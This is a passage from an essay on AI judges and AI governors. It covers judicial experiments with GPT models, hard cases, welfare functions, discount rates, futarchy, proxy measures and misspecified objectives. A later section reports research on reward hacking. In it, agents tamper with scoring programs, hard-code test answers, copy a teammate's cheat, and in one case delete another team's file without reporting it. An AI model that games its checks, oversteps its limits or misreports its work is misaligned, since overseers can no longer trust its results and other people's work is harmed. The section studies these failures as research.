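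Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider sympathy, but sympathy still did not affect its decisions. They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about five fictional judges with rival philosophies, and it predicted that two would uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal realist, it reached the same result as before and gave policy reasons for it.

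They then ran six other models, each at two randomness settings. GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges, and all the others were closer to the students. Some newer models that could read the full documents did react to sympathy, though at one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on the sympathetic defendant.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them gave reasons that contradicted their own votes, which GPT-4o never did. A panel that read only the opinions, as in Volokh's test, could not have seen that the defendant's character had affected the judges' decisions.

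### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are unusual work for a judge, so the second experiment in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a mundane question about a car accident. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put the same question to 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. Posner and Saran switched to GPT-5 for this experiment, which was then OpenAI's newest model.

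A driver has an accident that severely injures his passenger, a friend. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things. The first was whether judges had to apply a rule or a standard. The rule, for judges sitting in Wyoming, was to use the law of the state where the accident happened. The standard, for judges sitting in South Dakota, was to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They always put the accident in one state and the friends' homes in the other, and varied which was which. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was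 more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight resulting versions.

GPT-5 followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, in all 200 runs. The judges followed it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. They followed it in 10 of 13 cases under Wyoming's rule and 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 chose the friends' home state every time, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. The judges scored almost the same as GPT-4.1, but their decisions looked nearly random. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a judge who always applies the same wrong principle from one who is guessing, although a lawyer advising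 a client would much rather appear before the first.

### Scoring a standard as if it had one answer

Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error for comparison, but they doubt it is right for South Dakota. The standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It lists several connections for a court to consider, including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, the state where both parties live is "likely to be" the one with the most significant relationship. Klerman and Spamann argued that South Dakota's courts had in effect turned this into a rule.

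Posner and Saran think the same materials allow other answers. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the passenger's medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and Posner and Saran are not sure that such a ruling is wrong.

Some of the judges did make plain mistakes, however. After the accident the driver moved to another state. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that the experimenters counted as errors, the judge said that the friends lived in different states, although the law looks at where they lived when the accident happened. The appendix to Posner and Saran's paper has enough detail to score the judges in three ways:

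| How to score the South Dakota rulings | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the friends' home state is correct | 32 of 61 (52%) | 100% |
| Either state is acceptable, unless the judge departed from the home state after making the mistake about residence | 44 of 61 (72%) | 100% |
| Either state is acceptable | 58 of 61 (95%) | 100% |

The middle row seems the fairest, though some of those 14 judges might have reached the same result without the mistake. The last row is too generous because a judge could pass under the standard by tossing a coin. GPT-5 scores 100% on every row, but its lead over the judges shrinks from 48 points to 5.

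This is a small example of the relocation objection. Klerman and Spamann needed a right answer to run their experiment, so they chose a reading of the standard, and under that reading 26 of 61 rulings were errors. Engineers who built a tribunal would also need right answers, and their published accuracy figure would depend on readings that few people outside the project would see.

### Better judge or worse?

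Formalism in law means deciding by rules and precedent alone. Realists hold that judges also decide by policy, morality and sympathy, and many think judges are often right to do so. To a formalist, GPT-5 is clearly the better judge of the car accident, because it applied the rule or the usual reading of the standard, whichever the law supplied, and did not look for a way round the cap because of the passenger's injuries.

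A realist can look at the same figures and worry that a judge that never departs from the rules could endanger the rule of law, if such departures help the law develop and keep the public's trust. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages. In the experiment, the judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. Two judges in Wyoming refused to apply Kansas law despite the rule, both citing a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that such judges may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured woman, and that South Dakota's standard let them justify this or perhaps even required it.

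The data only partly support this reading. In 19 of the 29 decisions where the judges departed from the experimenters' answer, they spared the passenger the cap. In the other 10, they imposed it when the experimenters' answer would have given her the full sum. A wish to compensate her could explain at most the first 19. Posner and Saran accept that the sample is too small to establish that the judges were averse to the cap at all. A realist could also approve of sparing an injured passenger without approving of the war crimes judges, who seem to have gone easier on a defendant because he was likeable.

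In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that unless law students make better judges than professionals do, GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decides like a student. This assumes that experience as a judge improves judgement about when to depart from precedent. It may, but it could also make judges more confident in their own sympathies. Students could be better than professionals at applying a precedent and worse at nearly everything else a judge does, such as running a trial.

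Experienced judges discount precedent, but by Hume's Law it doesn't follow that they ought to. Formalists face the same problem, because GPT-5's perfect score makes it the better judge only if a good judge always follows the law as the experimenters defined it. Posner and Saran conclude that there is "no objective standard" for saying whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better. They would allow AI to judge only where it can apply rules mechanically, society agrees that it should, and humans can review the result.

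### Do hard cases have right answers?

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a word like "reasonably" leaves the judge a choice. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in the park clearly bans a family car. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it bans a child's electric toy car. Hart thought the purpose of the rule might not settle it either, because the people who wrote it may never have considered how much quiet to give up for children's fun. A judge who has to decide about the toy car has discretion, and makes a little new law by using it. Hart still thought that rules settle the great mass of ordinary cases, so he was not an extreme realist.

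Ronald Dworkin replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. One of his examples was an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought that judges in hard cases should look for the interpretation that fits the existing law and gives it the best moral justification. He imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could always find it (hence the title of Cox's paper). On this view, a hard case nearly always has a right answer, even if able lawyers keep disagreeing and nobody can prove who is right.

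A legal benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models, needs an answer key. If Hart is right, the key can give one answer for each ordinary case but should accept more than one for cases like the toy car. Checking a model's answer to an ordinary case against the key would then be a characterising judgement in Nagel's sense. This division fits Posner and Saran's suggestion that AI should decide only the mechanical cases. But somebody has to decide which cases are ordinary, and Klerman and Spamann saw the South Dakota standard as ordinary while Posner and Saran saw it as open.

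If Dworkin is right, the answer key can have a single answer for nearly every case, but whoever writes it must decide which interpretation gives the law its best moral justification, and could get this wrong even if every expert agreed with them. A wrong key could also reverse a ranking. In the car accident case, one side argued that South Dakota's standard pointed to the place of the accident. If that was the right answer in all the South Dakota versions, GPT-5's score falls from 100% to 50%, because it chose the friends' home state every time, and the judges' score rises to 36 out of 61, or 59%, which puts them ahead of GPT-5.

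### Writing the answer key

Some reference answers hold on either view. For example, anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case that a lawyer cites exists. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, contrasts citing nonexistent cases with omissions, such as an AI tool's failure to mention a controlling precedent. Nothing in the text shows that the precedent is missing, so a reviewer has to redo the research to find it. Williams also finds that New York's court rules and professional guidance call for legal AI error rates that do not exist, and that existing studies count failures without grading how serious they are. Grading seriousness would itself require value judgements, such as whether inventing a case is worse than overlooking one.

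Other benchmarks take their reference answers from people. Posner and Saran describe a study in which Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects count as vehicles under the park rule, and compared its answers with those of human respondents. This is a sensible way to find out what "vehicle" ordinarily means, but it would not tell a judge whether the park ought to be quiet. Posner and Saran also complain that many researchers say a model performs legal tasks "competently" or "reasonably" without making clear what they mean.

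On contested questions, the choice of model can matter more than the facts of the case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about this. Without being told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not judging a dispute, but a benchmark with one reference answer would have given one of them a near-perfect score and the other a score near zero.

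Posner and Saran prefer experiments to real cases partly because an experiment's design fixes the "legally correct" outcome in advance, whereas in real litigation it is often unclear. A ministry that tests a disability tribunal has to use real claims, or something close to them. It could leave out the claims that depend on the word "reasonably", but then it would not learn how the tribunal handles the claims where people most need a good judge. If it instead accepted either answer to those claims, a tribunal that refused every such claimant would get full marks on them.

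Another option is to record how human members split on a claim, say seven to three in favour of granting it, and build the tribunal to match. Hasday suggests something similar for baseball, where a machine could call pitches at the corners of the strike zone strikes 60% of the time if people thought that best. A disability tribunal that worked this way would grant seven out of ten identical claims and refuse the other three at random. It would lose the consistency that made an AI judge attractive.

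## What counts as a good outcome of government, and how it is measured

The disability tribunal has a statute to apply, however vague. That statute doesn't help the ministry that runs the tribunal decide how much to spend on disability benefits. An AI governor can forecast how each possible budget would affect people's incomes, but it can't recommend a budget without a rule for ranking the results.

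Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. It turns a description of how well off everyone is into a single number, which is higher for a better result. Imagine a country with three groups of equal size and a choice of three budgets. (The incomes are invented, in thousands of pounds a year.)

| Budget | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
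| Growth | 10 | 50 | 120 | 180 | 60,000 |
| Mixed | 20 | 50 | 90 | 160 | 90,000 |
| Floor | 30 | 35 | 40 | 105 | 42,000 |

With the same forecasts, the ranking of the budgets depends on how the incomes are combined. The growth budget ranks first if the incomes are added, and the mixed budget ranks first if they are multiplied. (Economists usually add the logarithms of the incomes, which gives the same ranking as multiplying them.) If only the poorest group's income counts, in the spirit of Rawls, the floor budget ranks first, although its total income is 42% lower than the growth budget's.

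These rules differ only in a number, which economists often write as η (eta), that sets how much more an extra pound counts when it goes to a poorer person. If one person has half the income of another, an extra pound for the poorer one counts 2^η times as much. At η = 0 every pound counts the same, which gives the sum. At η = 1 the poorer person's pound counts double, which gives the same ranking as the product. As η grows, the ranking approaches one based only on the poorest group's income. With these incomes, the growth budget ranks first when η is below about 0.56, the floor budget when it is above about 2.4, and the mixed budget in between. The UK Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising policies suggests 1.3, which would select the mixed budget.

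Choosing η requires a value judgement as well as facts about psychology. Researchers can survey how satisfied people at different incomes are with their lives. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, adding it up gives η = 1, but using that value assumes that governments ought to judge outcomes by total satisfaction. Someone who thinks the poor have a stronger claim on the state would want a higher η whatever the survey results.

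Income is also an incomplete measure of how well off people are. A wheelchair user on £30,000 may spend £8,000 of it on equipment and transport that other people don't need. The economist Amartya Sen used disability to argue that people with equal incomes can have very unequal lives. Leaving out these differences would be a serious omission when judging a disability budget, so the designers would have to decide what to add to income and how much it should count.

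### A pound in a hundred years

Government spending also affects people who are not born yet. Suppose a flood will cost a city £1 billion in a hundred years. To compare that loss with spending today, economists divide it by (1 + r)^100, where r is the annual discount rate. The loss is worth about £249 million today at a rate of 1.4%, and about £12 million at 4.5%. An AI governor using the lower rate would recommend a £100 million sea wall certain to prevent the flood, and one using the higher rate would reject it.

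These are roughly the rates on the two sides of a long dispute about climate change. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government in 2006, used about 1.4% and called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a slower start, with a rate of around 4.5% in some versions of his model. Both men built their rates from the same formula, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

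r = δ + ηg

Here g is the rate at which people get richer, and η is the same as before. If people in a hundred years are richer than people today, an extra pound adds less to their welfare, so a higher η means a higher discount rate. δ (delta) is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, regardless of how rich they are.

Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%. Nordhaus's 2013 model set δ at 1.5% and η at 1.45, and growth of about 2.07% would then give a rate of 4.5%. Changing Stern's numbers into these one at a time gives an idea of how much depends on each:

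| Change | Discount rate | Value today of losing £1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's figures | 1.4% | £249 million |
| Raise δ to 1.5% | 2.8% | £63 million |
| Also raise η to 1.45 | 3.4% | £36 million |
| Also raise growth to 2.07% | 4.5% | £12 million |

(The share of the fall due to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made.) The last step reflects a factual disagreement about growth, and the next century will show who was right. But no observation could settle the value of δ. Stern kept it just above zero to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise counted future generations equally. Nordhaus thought an economist should choose numbers that match the returns people demand when they save and invest.

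Market returns are facts, but by Hume's Law they can't show, without a further premise, that a government ought to use them to weigh the interests of people who can't yet trade. Nordhaus has a better argument for using them. If ordinary investments grow at 4.5% a year, £12 million invested today would become about £1 billion in a hundred years, so future people would gain more from the investment than from an expensive sea wall. This works if the government would leave the money alone for a century and then give it to the people the wall would have protected, which seems optimistic.

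Because η is shared, a designer who raised it to make the disability budget more generous to the poor would also raise the discount rate if growth continued, and the sea wall would then look like bad value. The designer could easily do this without noticing.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

If choices like δ and η can't be avoided, perhaps they can at least be made in one place, where voters can see them. The economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* makes the clearest proposal of this kind, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Betting markets would then decide which policies to adopt by estimating which ones would raise welfare on that measure.

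He argues first that even rich democracies often adopt policies that experts could have told them were harmful. He thinks markets would do better, because people who know nothing either stay out or lose their money, while anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. His examples include markets that predicted US elections better than opinion polls did, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. He also thinks measuring welfare after the fact isn't very hard, since travellers can easily tell rich, satisfied countries from poor, miserable ones. But a measure that distinguishes such different countries may be too imprecise for choosing between two disability budgets.

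Under the procedure Hanson describes in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, anyone could pay perhaps $1 million to put forward a bill, and would win perhaps $10 million if it passed. Each bill would have two markets, where people trade assets that pay out according to national welfare as officials later measure it. The organisers would call off the trades in one market if the bill failed, and the trades in the other if it became law.

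Suppose, using invented prices, that someone proposes a higher disability benefit and each asset pays £1 per point on the welfare measure. On the day of the decision, the asset trades at an average of £104 in the if-adopted market and £101 in the if-not-adopted market, and the average gap between buyers' and sellers' offers is £1. The £3 difference between the markets is more than the £1 gap, so the benefit goes up without any legislator voting on the benefit itself.

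An AI governor could replace the speculators and forecast how each proposal would affect the measure, while the legislature would keep control of what the measure contained. Elected representatives, not engineers, would therefore still make the value judgements. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson similarly says that futarchy would change how a democracy gathers information but leave the value part alone.

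The economist Tyler Cowen has written of the slogan, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." The choice of η is a good example. Legislators might set it at 1 because they believe that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If they are wrong, no trader can make money by correcting them, because the bets pay out on the official measure and not on how people's lives go.

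People care about policies themselves as well as their results. Many claimants would object to an intrusive medical examination even if it raised average welfare by directing money to the right people. The legislature could respond by subtracting points from the measure for every intrusive examination. If it did this for every policy that people dislike regardless of its results, it would soon be voting on policies again, because it would have to set a penalty for each one.

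Hanson has replied to worries about badly written measures that people's unstated judgements about particular cases also contain many mistakes. This seems fair, since legislators who vote on a benefits bill today also mix their values with dubious beliefs, in a way nobody can inspect. Cowen's objection is strong against the idea that futarchy would cleanly separate values from beliefs, but it doesn't show that futarchy would be worse than an ordinary parliament.

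Hanson also expects the first measure to be wrong. In the Cato essay, it begins as a discounted sum of future GDP (the total value of what the economy produces), so the legislature would have to put a discount rate into law before the first bet. Later bills could add leisure, happiness or artistic achievement. As a safeguard, two extra markets on each proposal would use the definition of welfare in force a year later, and could veto the proposal. Suppose a bill would push people who look after disabled relatives into paid work. GDP would rise, because it counts paid work but not unpaid care. But if traders expect the legislature to add unpaid care to the measure within a year, the two extra markets could block the bill. The safeguard would not help with a mistake that the legislature takes ten years to notice.

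Hanson's longer paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), considers 33 design issues. One problem with any such market is purely factual. If people expect the government to adopt expensive bills mainly when the economy is doing well, the price in the if-adopted market will reflect both the good economy and the bill's effect. Basing the decision on the price reduces this problem, because officials can't then act on private information, but traders may still learn something about the economy from a bill's passage.

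### Measuring something nobody can see

Whether markets or an AI governor do the forecasting, someone has to turn welfare into numbers that a statistics office can collect. Nobody can directly observe welfare, need, hardship or the quality of a tribunal, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach borrow a way of checking proxies from the social sciences. They call the unobservable thing a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Suppose the ministry measures disabled people's need by how often they see a doctor. People in worse health do tend to see doctors more, but the measure misses some needs, such as pain that no doctor can treat. It also picks up things other than need, such as living next to a surgery, which makes people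 go more often. And once claimants find out about the measure, they will book appointments just to have them on record. Jacobs and Wallach treat the effects of using a measure as part of its validity, so an evaluation has to include them.

They also stress that many constructs are contested. Two officials may disagree about whether doctor's visits measure need because one defines need as how ill a person is and the other as how much a payment would help them, and better statistics could not resolve that disagreement.

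#### Health costs and health needs

A well-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of software that hospitals used to find patients for a programme offering extra nursing attention and easier appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

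Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so predicted costs understated how sick they were. Replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed would have raised the Black share of those qualifying from 17.7% to 46.5%.

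Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when a model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer to test a target that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the measured bias. The software is old, and a hospital would probably build it differently now, but the case shows how much can depend on one line of a specification. An engineer could have chosen cost as the target simply because billing data are complete and easy to get. Comparing such a system's error rates across groups raises further questions of fairness, but those are separate from the mistake here, which was the choice of target.

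#### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor proxy for health from the beginning. Other proxies are good at first and get worse because people rely on them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

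Suppose the ministry scores the disability tribunal by how many of its refusals appeal judges overturn, and the number is 24 for every 1,000 refusals. The tribunal could lower this number by deciding claims more carefully. It could also lower it to 6, without improving its decisions, by writing letters so discouraging that three-quarters of the people who would have won an appeal never file one.

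This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose the ministry tests 100 versions of the tribunal on 500 claims each, and every version is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best of the hundred will typically score about 93% by luck. If the ministry buys that version, it will still be right only 90% of the time in use. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) list this among four ways in which optimising for a measure goes wrong. In another, a pattern that held over the normal range fails at the extremes. For example, the ministry might notice that shorter letters are clearer, select for short letters, and end up with a tribunal that writes only one sentence. In the other two, a designer tries to improve results by changing something that accompanies success but doesn't cause it, or other people deliberately exploit the measure for their own ends.

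### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Sometimes designers measure each thing on their list correctly but leave something important off it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the effects of such an omission mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine. The machine then improves its score on the attributes it was given for as long as it can.

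Their first theorem is that if the machine's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

The proof assumes that resources are limited and that increasing any attribute always uses more of them. It also assumes that the machine's score rises with every attribute in its objective, and that the machine eventually gets as close as possible to the best score available. Under these assumptions, the machine cuts the attributes missing from its objective because they use resources without raising its score.

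Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100 because users have limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since these are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path under this formula, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

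| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best overall balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Machine finishes | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of this path, the machine makes things better. Designers who tested it early would see revenue, engagement and perhaps even users' happiness rise together, and they might reasonably conclude that their objective was good enough. After the point of best balance, the machine's score keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually below where it started.

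A missing attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Claimants could tolerate the worst letter the tribunal could send if it was still readable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which outcomes become arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, relative to the resources it takes, as people have more of it. This is probably true of most things that governments provide.

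The assumption that every attribute uses up resources looks less secure. Clear letters might save the tribunal money because fewer people would phone to ask what they mean. Scoring a machine only on speed would then favour clear letters, even without an instruction to keep them clear. Real ministries also stop long before they have made every possible improvement. The theorems are a warning about software that keeps optimising, but they do not show how soon an ordinary system would pass its best point.

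#### Stopping to change the objective

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the machine from changing anything outside its objective. Any rise in its score is then a real improvement, provided the designers have given the attributes in the objective the right relative values. But they accept that such a machine is hard to build, since it would have to avoid changing a long and partly unknown list of things.

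Another is to let people change the objective at regular intervals. At each stage they would include the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they require, and replace them as priorities or resource needs change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this gives steady improvement for a time if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Without the assumption about waste, there is no such guarantee, because the machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once.

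Hanson's legislature, which revises the definition of welfare from time to time, is a political version of this second remedy. A parliament that amends the measure once a year can probably keep up with a government that passes a few hundred laws, but it would struggle to supervise an AI governor that moved money between budgets every night. Each revision also requires somebody to decide what matters most, so the system depends on value judgements for as long as it runs.

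#### The same problem in contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention several reasons, including mistakes, terms that nobody could enforce, and the effort of thinking everything through and writing it down. Designers leave things out of objectives for much the same reasons.

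Contracts between people usually work despite their gaps. Suppose the ministry pays a doctor for each claimant she examines, and the contract doesn't mention politeness. She could examine more people by being curt with them. Most doctors wouldn't be very curt, because they have professional standards and reputations, and a court might read some duties into the contract that nobody wrote down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have argued that AI systems will need some equivalent of these outside constraints, since better drafting alone can't fill all the gaps.

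The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* has no such background, but current AI systems have something like it. A language model trained on millions of polite letters will tend to write politely without being instructed to, so the theorem's model fits a simple program that maximises clicks better than it fits today's systems. Researchers can test how far these systems can be trusted to fill the gaps in an objective.

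### How often current models exploit their tests

Reward hacking is the usual name for what happens when an AI system exploits a gap of this kind. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of how often models do this, along with other safety tests. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools.)

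| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures are from Faisal (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring program, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. In terms of the theorem, the other team's work was an attribute missing from the objective.

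The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but small differences near the top of the table may not mean much. According to Faisal, the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The scenarios are computer tasks, and a model that behaves well in them could behave differently when it ranks hospital budgets. Still, the low figures are good evidence that reward hacking is avoidable in capable models. A ministry would have more reason to worry about reward hacking if it used Gemini 3.8 Flash to run its tribunal than if it used GPT-6.2 Astra.

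Agents working together may be more likely to game a grader than one working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. That figure is hard to interpret because some people might read the instruction as permission. The effect of seeing a teammate cheat is clearer. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If a tribunal's agents shared their drafts and one found that empty but well-organised reasons scored well with the AI grader, the others could copy it.

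Developers can fix some of this by repairing the test. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, describe agents that solved a task by finding information they were not supposed to have and would not have in the real situation. A better test would block access to that information. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI-risk research institute MIRI, reports that agents also write the expected answers directly into their programs to pass automated tests, and sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool the grader. In one set of results it quotes, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

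A model that describes an exploit as legitimate may be rationalising, or it may have misunderstood the task's purpose. Efroni notes that human inspectors and AI graders can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. He plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect automatically when an agent uses one. This makes counting much more reliable, but a person must first decide that using the loophole violates the task's intent. That is usually obvious for a coding task. But if the task is to "reduce the benefits backlog" and the agent closes every claim with a missing form, officials might disagree about whether it cheated or did what the minister wanted.

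### Value choices and plain errors

One way to classify a failure is to ask whether people who share the designers' aim would want to correct it. By this test, the health cost algorithm was a plain error. Hospitals wanted to find patients with complex needs, and anyone with that aim has a reason to stop using cost alone. An insurance company that bought the same software to forecast its bills would have had nothing to correct. Similarly, anyone testing how well an agent programs would want to stop it from finding the answers online, and a minister who wants an accurate tribunal would not want to be misled by a version that scored best out of a hundred through luck. Engineers and statisticians can fix these errors without taking a political side.

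Choosing δ is a value judgement, because Stern and Nordhaus could agree on every forecast and still disagree about δ. So is choosing between the growth budget and the floor budget. Many other choices involve both facts and values. Counting chronic conditions was a better way to find sick patients than predicting their costs, but a simple count gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure. Doctors can say which condition is more likely to kill a patient, but they can't determine from medicine alone how many years of pain should count as much as an early death.

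Outsiders find it particularly hard to tell whether an omission was deliberate or an oversight. One legislature might leave unpaid care out of its welfare measure after a long debate, and another because nobody thought of it. The two measures would be identical, and an AI governor would choose the same policies with either. The public would need a record of the designers' reasons to know whether to demand a correction, for an oversight, or an election, for a deliberate choice.

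This gives designers some room to describe a failure in whichever way suits them. A vendor with a bad proxy can call it a policy decision that the ministry approved, and a ministry can also present a policy decision as a technical correction. If a ministry using the 4.5% discount rate cut δ from 1.5% to 0.1% in a software update, the amount worth spending on the sea wall would rise from £12 million to £47 million, and the engineers could call the change a recalibration in the release notes.

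## Fairness measures and error thresholds

A disability tribunal rarely knows for certain whether a claimant can work, so it needs a rule for how sure it must be before it refuses her claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how sure we need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People want much stronger evidence about the drug because a mistake about it could kill someone.

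Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this judgement was partly ethical and belonged to the scientist's job. Statisticians have conventions for it, such as the 5% significance level, but he quotes a textbook's concession that there is "nothing sacred" about them.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same reasoning. Suppose a batch of vaccine is very probably free of live polio virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a pet monkey, but too low for a doctor to give it to a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore give one of them the wrong advice. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting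 hypotheses, so that the doctor and the vet can each apply their own values.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% accepts the hypothesis that it is 97%, and so must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For instance, a scientist who estimates a probability of 62% but can report only "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide which error would be worse.

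An AI adviser could, at least in principle, use Jeffrey's solution by giving officials a probability and leaving the decision to them, but an AI judge can't, because "62% likely to be entitled" isn't a ruling. Paying claimants a share of the benefit equal to their probability of being entitled would give nearly everyone the wrong amount. The closest an AI judge could come is to calculate the probability and apply a cut-off set by someone else, such as the legislature.

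### From costs to a cut-off

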